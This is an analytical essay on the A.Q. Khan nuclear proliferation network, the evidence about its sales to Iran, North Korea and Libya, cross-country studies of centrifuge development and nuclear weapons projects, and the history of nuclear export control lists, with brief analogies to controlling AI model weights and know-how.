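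Western export controls were meant to stop goods from reaching Pakistan, but only Pakistan could control what left the country, and the nuclear laboratory's cargo did not go through ordinary customs inspection. From the late 1980s, Khan and his colleagues also advertised their technology by publishing papers on centrifuge construction, which contained details that Western governments kept classified. At an arms fair in Karachi in 2000, staff at his laboratory's stand offered brochures for nuclear technology and assured a reporter that the government had approved everything in them for export.

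Iran was the network's first known customer. It received drawings and sample machines in about 1987, then two containers of used P-1 centrifuges in 1994 or 1995. The account of the second sale comes from Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. He told the Malaysian police that Iran paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases. The Iranians complained about paying full price for old machines, some defective.

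Physical evidence supports the testimony in this case. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on the Iranian equipment. If Iran had made that material itself, it would have been much closer to a bomb than it had admitted, so Iran said the traces came from Pakistan. The parts also still had their suppliers' markings. Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but these concentrated on the material and sites it had declared.

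The evidence on North Korea is much weaker. Khan confessed to selling it centrifuge technology, and he visited the country at least 13 times while Pakistan was acquiring North Korean missiles. Some analysts suspect that Pakistan traded centrifuges for the missiles, but Pakistan says it paid money for them. In April 2003, German authorities had a ship stopped that was carrying metal tubes to North Korea, and the tubes were suitable for the outer casing of a P-2 centrifuge. At the time, North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme, and inspectors had no access to check.

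### Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges

Khan first offered centrifuges to Libya in January 1984, but the Libyans declined because the project was beyond their means. They agreed to a deal in 1991 and received some drawings and components. In 1992 the United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya for other reasons, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and took some. Libya tried again in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for another 200. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 P-2 machines and soon raised the order to 10,000.

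This chronology comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). In it, inspectors called a Libyan statement "consistent" when all the information they had supported it, and "not inconsistent" when they had too little information to confirm it but nothing credible against it. They called Libya's account of the P-2 order "consistent" because they could compare it with equipment, payments and shipping papers. They called its account of the early contacts only "not inconsistent".

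Libya had left those contacts out of the timeline it gave inspectors in 2003, and the IAEA learned of them from members of the network in 2007. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), who relied on Tahir, had dated the first contact to 1997. Both main witnesses, Libya and Tahir, thus gave incomplete accounts at first, even though they were supposed to be cooperating.

A P-2 has about 100 different components, so the order came to roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, estimate that the finished plant could have made 250 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for about nine bombs by the IAEA's measure. Libya may not have been able to run such a plant. Pakistan's laboratory could not easily supply so many machines, so the network arranged for workshops elsewhere to make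 them. The IAEA counted 13 countries where companies made or shipped the equipment, including Germany, Japan, Switzerland and South Korea.

Much of the public analysis of this order comes from one organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. Its president, David Albright, wrote or co-wrote several of the main studies, newspapers relied on its reports, and it assisted the Swiss prosecutors. When these accounts agree, it is often because one repeats another.

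### The Scomi workshop in Malaysia

In 2001 Tahir gave part of the order to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group. Its factory outside Kuala Lumpur had about 30 permanent staff, who believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Friedrich Tinner's son Urs joined as technical consultant in April 2002. He took back his drawings whenever the workers finished a component and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his personnel file.

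Malaysia's export controls should have stopped the parts, but the law did not cover them. Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, and the police argued that the protocol would not have applied to basic components anyway. The police also showed photographs of the parts to experts from Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute, who could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge because many other machines use similar parts. A customs officer would have had even less chance of identifying them. To recognise the parts, an inspector needed to see many of them together or already know about the network.

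The police report is strongest where it relies on company files. It establishes that SCOPE made four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, and it names the companies that received them. The police found no documents at SCOPE that mentioned Libya. They concluded that its managers had not known the purpose of the work, but this conclusion rests on what staff and Tahir told them. The report's findings also need independent confirmation because of the company's political ties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) notes that the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company was the prime minister's son, although the prime minister told investigators to proceed "without fear or favor". American officials reportedly doubted the police account.

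The police said the 300 tons of aluminium sold to SCOPE were free of export controls. The supplier's invoices allow a partial check of this claim. One from June 2002, included in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), is addressed to Urs Tinner at SCOPE and lists tubes for P-1 rotors. Exporters usually need a licence for such tubes. According to the institute, another Malaysian company near SCOPE turned them into rotors.

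The police were therefore wrong about at least one item, or had not seen the invoice. The invoice only records a sale, so it does not prove that SCOPE's managers knew what the tubes were for. The institute also chose these papers from several hundred. Still, they show how openly the trade ran, with ordinary faxes about late deliveries and requests for a discount on poor metal.

Some reports made the SCOPE contract look bigger than it was. Laufer put its value at $13 million, as did Breivik and Toft. The police gave 13 million Malaysian ringgit, or about $3.4 million, so somebody probably confused the currencies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, summarising the Washington institute, reported that SCOPE's share was up to 15% of all the components. That matches its share of the types of part, 14 out of about 100, but the reported 25,000 pieces would be only 2.5% of a million. SCOPE, the network's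 largest known workshop, had made a small part of the order and none of the rotating parts, which are the hardest to produce.

### The Tinners, Turkey and Dubai

Some parts crossed several borders before they were complete. SCOPE's predecessor bought aluminium for the P-2's motor casings from the Singapore supplier and had it sent to a Swiss company, which machined it. The casings then went to Turkey, where a workshop fitted the motors. Officials at each border saw ordinary metalwork going to a country that seemed harmless.

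Albright and Hinderstein found that most of the items in Libya had come through Dubai, some of them more than once. Suppliers shipped the goods to Dubai with false end-user certificates, the documents exporting governments use to check who will use an item and for what. Workers in Dubai then repacked the goods and sent them on to Libya. The exporting governments usually accepted the certificates without visiting the buyer, and Dubai placed few controls on goods passing through its free trade zone.

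The Tinner case began in 2004, after the IAEA gave the Swiss authorities a list of two companies and 15 people, Swissinfo reported. Swiss export controls had not exposed the family. By 2004 Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco had also worked for the CIA. Friedrich Tinner told the court that he had made the first contact, and the family signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company in June 2003. The press had reported that Urs began working for the CIA as early as 2000 and sabotaged some of the parts. The invoices make that account harder to believe, because in March 2002 he was still insisting on better metal.

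Both governments then hindered the prosecution. The United States gave the Swiss no legal assistance. In 2007 the Swiss cabinet refused to authorise charges over the family's work for foreign intelligence and ordered the destruction of everything the police had seized. *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, 2011) confirms that none of the seized computer drives survived, though the investigating magistrate recovered copies of some files.

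In 2012 the three men admitted that they had knowingly helped Libya's weapons programme. The court accepted a plea bargain under which Urs received 50 months, Marco 41 months and their father a suspended sentence of two years. The sons had already served their time while awaiting trial. The judges thought the sentences too light but feared that a full trial would collapse without the missing evidence. They put the family's income at 25.6 million Swiss francs, of which 22.5 million came from Tahir. The convictions are firm evidence that the Tinners took part, but because of the plea bargain, no court heard all the evidence, and much of the detail remains untested.

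### The piping system in South Africa

Centrifuges need pipes, pumps and valves to carry the gas into and out of the cascades. At a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, to find a company that could build such a system. Wisser recruited Johan Meyer, an old acquaintance from South Africa's former nuclear weapons programme. Meyer's firm, Tradefin, built the system over three years in an open part of its factory, tested it, took it apart and packed it into 11 freight containers.

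The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reconstructed these events from court affidavits and police statements. Tahir had told Wisser that the pipes were for a refinery. Meyer later admitted under oath that he knew they were for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said Meyer had no idea which country wanted it. Wisser maintained that he had thought the pipes were for a water purification plant. A magistrate found this hard to believe, given Wisser's experience in the nuclear industry.

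South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members promise to control nuclear exports. Membership may even have helped the network, because other members shipped goods to South African companies and hardly checked how they would be used. In December 2003 American officials warned the South Africans about Tradefin. The police investigated but found only the record of a lathe that the firm had imported from Dubai and later sent back. Investigators had since found the lathe in Libya. The police did not find the two-storey piping system until they raided the factory in September 2004.

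Tahir told the Malaysian police that the attempt to obtain pipes in South Africa had failed. Either he did not know the truth or he was protecting his partners. Investigators who trusted him would have missed the largest piece of equipment in the case. Meyer's firm also planned to make rotors but gave up because it couldn't get the right steel.

The system could serve 1,000 centrifuges, a tenth of Libya's order. The newspaper wrote that it could have supported several bombs a year, but Daniel Geiges, an engineer who helped build it, estimated about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which is closer to one bomb. His estimate agrees with the 250 kg that Albright and Hinderstein calculated for a plant ten times as large.

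The courts were lenient. Wisser and Geiges received prison terms of up to 18 years but served none of that time in prison, because the court replaced the terms with five years of mostly house arrest. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had organised this part of the order, was sentenced to five and a half years in Germany and served two. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer in return for his evidence.

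### The seizure from the BBC China

In October 2003 the German-registered freighter BBC China was carrying containers from Dubai to Libya. American and British intelligence had learned of the cargo by watching the Khan network, and they arranged for the ship to divert to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers. No export licensing office had stopped the goods along the way.

The police listed about 25,400 seized parts of nine kinds. None were rotors, so the parts could not have made even one centrifuge, though some accounts counted them as 1,000. Officials left another consignment, which included centrifuge parts from Turkey, on the ship. It reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves. Tahir said he had sent Libya another shipment of electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that nobody stopped it.

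The seizure nevertheless helped persuade Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up his weapons programmes that December, and his officials then gave inspectors documents that exposed much of the network. The United States had suspected Khan for years but had shared too little evidence to force Pakistan to act. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, now told President Pervez Musharraf that the United States would soon publish what it knew, and Pakistan detained Khan. Governments changed their export rules in response, but the changes came too late to affect the Libyan order.

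### How far the Pakistani state was involved

Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said that he alone was responsible. Musharraf pardoned him almost at once and insisted that the government knew nothing because the nuclear scientists had worked so autonomously. Khan later claimed instead that he had followed orders. Each man had a reason to blame the other, and Pakistan let the IAEA submit only written questions.

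Other senior Pakistanis contradicted each other. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister during some of the sales to Iran, said she had forbidden nuclear exports and that the army must have known. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief at the time, replied that the civilians had controlled Khan. Two former American officials say Beg spoke to them in 1990 and 1991 about sharing nuclear technology with Iran. Beg called the first of the officials' accounts a lie, but he admitted that Khan had told him about a shipment of used centrifuges. Khan also alleged that General Jehangir Karamat, a later army chief, knew about the trade with North Korea, which Karamat denied.

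Analysts disagree about how much official support Khan had. Albright and Rietz believe that he acted without government authority in Iran and Libya, and that in North Korea he went beyond what the government had approved. Breivik and Toft doubt that he could have done any of it unless powerful people at least silently accepted it. They point to the tight military security around the weapons programme, and to the rumours and leaks that had circulated in Western intelligence for decades. Laufer records that in 1999 the government also advertised its procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including centrifuges.

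The Pakistani state's role probably differed from one customer to another. The old machines that went to Iran had to leave a guarded site in Pakistan, so either someone in charge approved their removal or Khan could approve it himself. The Libyan P-2 order required much less help from the state, because foreign workshops were making the parts. Musharraf had also removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001, nine months before the contract with SCOPE. It is unclear whether the state helped supply the roughly two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride that Libya also received. Tahir said it came by air from Pakistan, while American intelligence suspected North Korea. Inspectors traced its route but could not confirm its origin.

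### What the customers received

Khan's customers bought different things. Libya wanted a finished plant, while Iran had its own engineers and mostly bought drawings, used machines and introductions to dealers, which it could use to build up its own programme.

| | Pakistan | Iran | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Copies of Urenco designs | P-1 from about 1987, P-2 by 1996 | P-1 in 1991, later instructions for making almost every P-2 part, and a bomb design |
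| Machines and parts | Unfinished rotor tubes, electrical equipment, bearings | Used P-1 machines and parts, about 500 machines' worth | 20 assembled P-1 machines, parts for 200 more, two sample P-2 machines and part of the P-2 order |
| Machine tools | Metalworking equipment from Europe | American officials suspected a sale but lacked proof | Lathes, furnaces and other equipment for a workshop, mostly from or through Spain and Italy |
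| Trained people | Khan himself | Training in Pakistan, suspected but unconfirmed | Seven or eight technicians sent on courses in Spain, and training from the Tinners |
| Supplier contacts | A list of about 100 companies | Probably the names of five dealers | None needed, since the network dealt with the suppliers |

Export controls apply most easily to machines and parts, which have to cross a border. Training is much harder to notice because a course on operating a lathe is an ordinary service, even when the students intend to make centrifuges. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023) uses Swiss court records to show that the Tinners gave Libya technical data and training for years while the authorities noticed almost none of it. Albright argues that states should report such transfers to the IAEA, whose Additional Protocol deals mainly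 with equipment and materials.

The drawings became harder to control when the network digitised them. Khan took paper copies in the 1970s, but by 2003 his partners kept centrifuge designs, manufacturing manuals and bomb plans as computer files. The IAEA called this a matter of serious concern because the files were easy to pass on. It also found that members of the network had substantial information about making a bomb, some of it more up to date than a related document inspectors found in Iran.

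Switzerland found it hard to get rid of its copies. The cabinet said it had the Tinner evidence destroyed because the bomb plans were dangerous, according to *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliament's oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation. Officials destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 drives. They had kept the order so secret that they couldn't search the whole government for duplicates, and copies later turned up in its archives. Other governments and the IAEA also had some of the material. The Swiss eventually destroyed the copies they had found while IAEA officials watched, except for a few enrichment papers that the agency kept.

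Nobody knows how many copies remain elsewhere. Albright and Rietz wrote in 2012 that the Tinners might still have some. Stolen AI model weights would present the same difficulty, since recovering one copy would not show whether others remain.

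## What comparisons across countries show about technical barriers

Most countries that have centrifuges neither stole nor bought them, though the Khan network makes it look as if they had to. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) uses the histories of twenty countries to argue that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge unaided. If Kemp is right, the technical barrier that export controls are meant to protect has mostly gone, and something else must explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

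### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp's evidence includes interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He gives the main figures in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a US Army War College collection. Of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do little to control. Fourteen developed such machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years.

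*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and a single diesel generator could power it.

Other accounts of the paper give slightly different counts, though a difference of one country hardly affects the argument. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the number of unaided countries at thirteen. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports fourteen, but from a study of 21 programmes.

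Kemp's result depends much more on what he counts as help. Between 1958 and 1960, the US government released Gernot Zippe's reports on the Soviet centrifuge. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its own centrifuge research secret, but it doubted the Soviet design and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. New programmes followed in nine countries, from Israel and France in about 1960 to Brazil in 1979, and almost all started from Zippe's reports. Kemp does not treat this as foreign assistance. That is sensible for policy, because no government can withdraw a published report. But it means the fourteen countries resemble the countries in the 1964 forecasts that knew about American work. Their programmes show that engineers can build a centrifuge from a good description, which is easier than inventing one.

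Kemp criticises other specialists for drawing their lessons only from recent smuggling cases, but his own count has a similar weakness because it covers only countries that obtained centrifuges. Fourteen out of twenty is not a success rate, since that would have to include every country that tried and failed. The list is also weighted towards countries with strong industries, such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden. India, China and Brazil are better evidence that a poorer country could do the same, but three cases give little support to a claim about nearly all states.

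Kemp can only judge how the countries that received foreign help would have done without it. He believes that Pakistan and Iran, which both had programmes before any foreign help arrived, would almost certainly have succeeded alone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on smuggling and export controls, says instead that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves. The historical record can't settle the disagreement, because none of the four went without foreign designs or parts long enough to show what it could do alone.

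### Why stolen drawings were not enough

Engineers know many things they cannot fully write down, such as how a good weld feels or which of several tolerances matters. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and people acquire it through practice. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that tacit knowledge explains much of the trouble Khan's designs caused.

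The simplest centrifuge has one short rotor that stays below the speeds at which it would vibrate dangerously. Khan's stolen design joined several rotor sections with flexible bellows and ran above those speeds. A longer, faster rotor separates more uranium, but it has to pass through the dangerous speeds without breaking, so small errors in manufacture matter more. The drawings did not give the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions, so an engineer whose rotor kept failing could not tell which features he could safely change.

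Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's design. By Kemp's estimate, which Montgomery cites, the new design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves. The drawings also lacked key manufacturing specifications, and the resulting compromises cancelled out the design's advantages. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume, the finished centrifuge performed worse than the machines that unaided programmes usually built.

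Comparing six years with two probably exaggerates the harm. Montgomery points out that the states that seek help are often those least able to use it. If Pakistan turned to stolen designs partly because its industry was weak, a simple machine might also have taken it more than two years.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew a much more hopeful conclusion from tacit knowledge. They suggested that the world might one day "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because the practical skill of designing them survives only in communities of working specialists. If governments stopped paying these specialists, the skill would fade even though the textbooks remained. But their argument was about weapon design, and it applies poorly to the simple centrifuge, because engineers in several countries learned whatever Zippe's reports had left out by building machines and seeing what went wrong.

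Complexity probably explains the difference. A small team can learn by trial and error when a machine has few parts, but in a complicated machine, mistakes are easier to make and harder to trace. If AI is similar, keeping know-how secret would protect the most advanced training methods for longer than it would protect older, simpler ones.

Experienced people can supply knowledge that drawings leave out. Kemp found only two countries, South Africa and Iraq, where foreign help was good enough and early enough to give them a useful centrifuge capability sooner. In both cases, that help came from experienced German engineers, not from Khan.

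### Libya and Iraq

Libya is the standard example of a state that could buy centrifuge equipment but not use it, and it left much of that equipment in the crates. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) quotes an American presidential commission, which concluded more generally that a state that can buy the parts cannot necessarily assemble them and make them work.

The Libyan example is a little less clear than it looks. Hymans writes that Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial plant in 1997, but that year's delivery was small, and Libya gave up before the network had delivered the large order that followed. Some of the equipment therefore stayed in crates because other parts never arrived. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the programme mainly as a bargaining chip, in which case it had little reason to hurry. Still, missing parts alone don't easily explain why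 Libya had no working plant after twenty years of intermittent effort, and Kemp agrees that Libya's own institutions held it back.

Iraq had more money, more engineers and better advice. It began its secret weapons project after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. It spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade but produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Hymans blames Saddam Hussein's government, which distrusted its scientists, divided them and ordered them about until they lost their early enthusiasm. The project also came to depend on foreign suppliers who exploited it.

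The IAEA estimated in 1997 that, without the Gulf War, Iraq could have built a bomb from its own material in 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that date was too early. The billion dollars paid for the whole weapons project, not only centrifuges, and the war cut the work short, so Iraq's case cannot establish how long a badly managed centrifuge programme takes. Still, good foreign advice on centrifuges was not enough to save a project that was failing in other ways.

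### Why later weapons projects did worse

Hymans found the same pattern when he compared all 17 projects in which a government had clearly committed itself to building a bomb. (Kemp's larger count of about 25 weapons programmes evidently uses a looser definition.)

| Start of project | Projects | Succeeded | Average time to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

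Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern, even with only 17 projects. If the ten successes had been distributed at random, the probability that all seven early projects would be among them is about 1 in 160. The success rate also fell as the technology became easier to obtain, which is the opposite of what one would expect if technology were the main obstacle.

Hymans rejects lack of money as an explanation, because the countries that failed had higher average incomes per person than those that succeeded ($5,520 against $3,773 in 1990 dollars). He thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of the slowdown, which had begun by the early 1990s, because inspections and export bans were weak until then. He settles on management as the main explanation. Most of the early projects belonged to states whose institutions kept politicians from interfering in technical decisions, while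 many of the later ones belonged to states where a ruler's personal wishes overrode such limits and loyal followers rose faster than competent engineers.

Foreign experts are of little use to a government that cannot judge their work. In 1948 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a secret island laboratory to develop controlled nuclear fusion. Richter reported success and Perón announced it to the world, but Richter had misread his own experiment. By backing him, Perón had lost the support of Argentina's real physicists.

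The management theory explains these cases well, but it can be made to fit almost any outcome. By its logic, Mao's China had the kind of government that should have failed, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting its programme. Hymans attributes this to an exceptional manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who shielded his scientists from politics. Pakistan's programme also succeeded, despite bitter internal rivalries and almost no control over Khan. Anyone who judges management after the fact will be tempted to rate it by whether the country built a bomb.

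A project can also end for reasons other than incompetence, as Iraq's did after it lost a war and Libya's did after it made a deal. In 2013, Hymans used Iran as an example of slow progress, but by 2026 it held uranium a short technical step from weapons-grade. Bad management seems to have greatly delayed Iran without stopping it.

### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Some political scientists have used statistics to estimate how much foreign help matters on average. Matthew Kroenig collected data on what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which covers state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material and the plants that make it (Wilson Center, *Book Discussion*). There were at least 14 such transfers between 1958 and 2002. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig compared countries that received this help with countries that did not, and found that it was an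 important factor in which states acquired nuclear weapons.

Matthew Fuhrmann made a similar argument about civilian nuclear cooperation. Using data on more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries with such agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a military threat. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* comes to the opposite conclusion in its title, even though it counts pursuing weapons as proliferation, as well as acquiring them. The two positions are partly compatible, because civilian help could double or triple a very small risk and most countries that received it would still never build a bomb.

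The main difficulty for all such studies is that suppliers do not hand out help at random. Suppose 20 of the world's 180 countries want a bomb, half of them will get one with or without help, and suppliers help ten of the 20. Five of the ten recipients (50%) then succeed, as do five of the other 170 countries (3%). Help appears to make a country 17 times as likely to get the bomb, although in this example it has no effect. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries that face similar threats and have similar industries, but they have no direct measure of how much a government wants a bomb.

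The bias can also run the other way. If the least capable states are the most eager for help, as Montgomery suggests, their failures will make help look less useful than it is.

The sample is also small, since only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them. The result can therefore depend on how a researcher classifies two or three cases. Khan's sales are hard to classify because analysts disagree about whether the Pakistani state was behind them. The statistics are reasonable evidence that receiving help is correlated with building weapons, but much weaker evidence about how many bombs a ban on help would have prevented.

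### Why so few capable states built the bomb

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, estimates in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build nuclear weapons as a hedge. Other estimates exceed forty. American officials once expected most such countries to build them. In 1963 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa followed later, and the other four never built one.

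Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany all had centrifuge programmes, so technology did not stop them. Robichaud gives four reasons why capable states held back:

- The United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies on condition that they did without bombs of their own.
- Export rules and inspections made a weapons programme slower and riskier.
- Governments that went ahead faced sanctions and sometimes air strikes.
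- Most countries came to regard nuclear weapons as something a respectable state does not acquire.

He suspects that the last of these, the norm, may have mattered most.

The cases fit this account fairly well. Japan, Australia and West Germany had American protection. Sweden had no such alliance and still did not build nuclear weapons, so protection cannot explain every case. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all had serious enemies and less reason to trust a protector. Kemp told MIT News that most states probably value good economic and security relations above a weapon they don't urgently need. He expects trouble from states that are isolated or believe their survival is at stake.

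Hymans thinks that abstaining from nuclear weapons takes less self-denial than people assume, because the weapons are useless for almost all military purposes. He also points out that a weapons programme needs scientists who want the bomb. Yugoslavia's president, Josip Broz Tito, ordered his scientists to build one, but many of them had trained in Western laboratories, where they met colleagues who found nuclear weapons repugnant and learned that they could have better careers abroad. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers left, and the programme declined. Khan also benefited from Western openness, so Hymans argues that anyone who wants to close laboratories to foreigners has to consider both men like Khan and the scientists who turned against the bomb.

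Each reason's contribution is hard to measure because the reasons grew stronger together. After India's 1974 test, the United States repeated its promises to allies, exporters agreed on stricter rules, and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975. A norm is especially hard to measure, since the main evidence for it is the behaviour it is meant to explain. But demand must have mattered a great deal. McNamara expected many more countries to build bombs if the cost fell by a factor of two to five. The centrifuge cut the cost of enrichment sharply, but new weapons programmes became rarer.

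### What a delay is worth

Kemp concludes that governments should rely less on controlling technology and more on changing the reasons states want nuclear weapons. He does not propose abolishing the controls. Nextgov reports that he thinks they still hinder advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and can make things harder for badly organised states like Libya. Jenkins notes that Kemp also accepts that controls can delay a country by forcing it to develop centrifuges and solve problems on its own.

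That time can be valuable if a government might change its mind. Suppose that in any year there is a probability p that it abandons its weapons project. The chance that it gives up before completing a project that takes n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Hymans found that successful projects took an average of seven years before 1970 and 17 years after. If a project has a 5% chance of ending early in any given year, the chance that it ends early is 30% over seven years and 58% over 17. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows how much of the ten-year difference is due to controls. If projects never ended early, a control would only postpone the bomb, but if some do, a control that any determined state could eventually overcome might still reduce the number of states that get one.

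If Kemp is right that a simple home-made centrifuge is quicker to develop than Khan's design, controls may actually help a country by keeping it from buying the more complicated machine. Its program would also be harder to detect. Montgomery argues that foreign orders gave intelligence agencies a trail to follow, which helped them expose the network and sabotage Iran's plant. He calls the spread of centrifuges a success for non-proliferation, because the difficult design slowed its buyers and their foreign orders exposed them. That is too strong, since Pakistan built its first bomb with centrifuges and North Korea has used them to enlarge its arsenal. His argument also assumes that Khan's customers would have done about as well without him, which Kemp and his critics cannot settle. Still, it suggests that controls can be useful even when they don't make parts scarce, because a state that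 has to smuggle parts may reveal what it is doing.

Changing motives is not easy either. Sokolski cites American attempts to persuade Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan to stop making enriched uranium or separating plutonium, and treats their failures as a warning against optimism. Delay is of little use unless governments act during it. In Libya, the long delay lasted until Gaddafi decided that he would gain more by giving up the program. The United States had ample time to apply pressure during Pakistan's ten years of work, but it put the war in Afghanistan ahead of sanctions.

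## Export control lists, interdiction and fuel supply offers

Governments cannot withdraw a published centrifuge design, but they can make the parts harder to buy. Since 1974 the main exporting countries have tried to do this with shared export control lists. The lists began with a single line about enrichment equipment and now specify the strength of steel and the performance of machine tools. Exporters have also offered secure fuel supplies to countries that might otherwise want their own enrichment plants.

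### How a trigger list works

Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may supply states without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce it, only if IAEA safeguards will cover the material. The treaty does not specify which equipment this means. A group of exporters called the Zangger Committee worked out a list in the early 1970s. Ten governments adopted it on 22 August 1974, and the text is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974).

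When a country outside the treaty orders a listed item, the seller's government may approve the sale only if nobody will divert the resulting material to nuclear explosives and IAEA safeguards will apply to it. The buyer must also promise not to pass the item to another such country without the same conditions. The Zangger Committee explains that the trigger list gets its name because the export "triggers" safeguards. The list therefore sets conditions on sales but does not ban them. Under the 1974 rules, safeguards covered only the plant that received the item, so a country could admit inspectors there and build another plant elsewhere.

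The rules applied only to buyers outside the treaty, because members already had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. That was a serious gap, since Iraq, Iran and Libya were members when they secretly bought centrifuge equipment.

The list had no legal force of its own. Each government made what the United Nations (2015) calls a unilateral declaration that it would apply the rules through its national export laws. Governments also disagreed about how much to include. According to the archive's summary of a 1979 British diplomatic file, *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), Britain worked to keep the list as short as possible and limit it to sensitive items. A short list is easy to enforce when it covers reactors and readily identifiable reactor parts, but centrifuge parts are hard to recognise. In 1974 the list did not mention centrifuges and had only one line on equipment for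 separating uranium isotopes.

### From whole centrifuges to steel and machine tools

India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fifteen governments announced the group's guidelines in January 1978, in letters reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). The guidelines applied to every buyer without nuclear weapons, whether or not it had joined the treaty. They also covered technical drawings and data, but exempted anything already public, including Zippe's reports.

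The guidelines allowed sales of enrichment plants but asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" and to encourage multinational plants instead of national ones. A buyer had to agree not to enrich beyond 20% without the supplier's consent. For at least 20 years after a country received centrifuge technology, any centrifuge plant it started would count as a copy and need safeguards, so nobody would have to prove where the design came from. This worked only when the buyer had signed such an agreement, so it did not cover countries that stole the technology.

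Some members could not apply the technology rules at first. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA that they did not yet have the necessary laws. In Switzerland, Friedrich Tinner was already supplying Khan.

The 1978 list named "gas centrifuge assemblies", but Pakistan was buying separate parts, such as unfinished rotor tubes. In 1984 fifteen members of the Zangger Committee described the parts individually in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding Export of Nuclear Material* (1984). The new text covered rotor tubes with walls no more than 12 mm thick and a diameter of 75 to 400 mm, made of a very strong steel, aluminium alloy or fibre composite. It also covered bearings and frequency changers, the electrical equipment that controls the motors. Pakistan had first approached a Dutch company for frequency changers in 1975.

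According to the 1984 text, many of the non-rotating parts are easy to make from common materials, but a plant needs thousands of each, so officials could look at quantities instead. The Khan network later made quantity a less reliable sign by dividing Libya's order among workshops in several countries.

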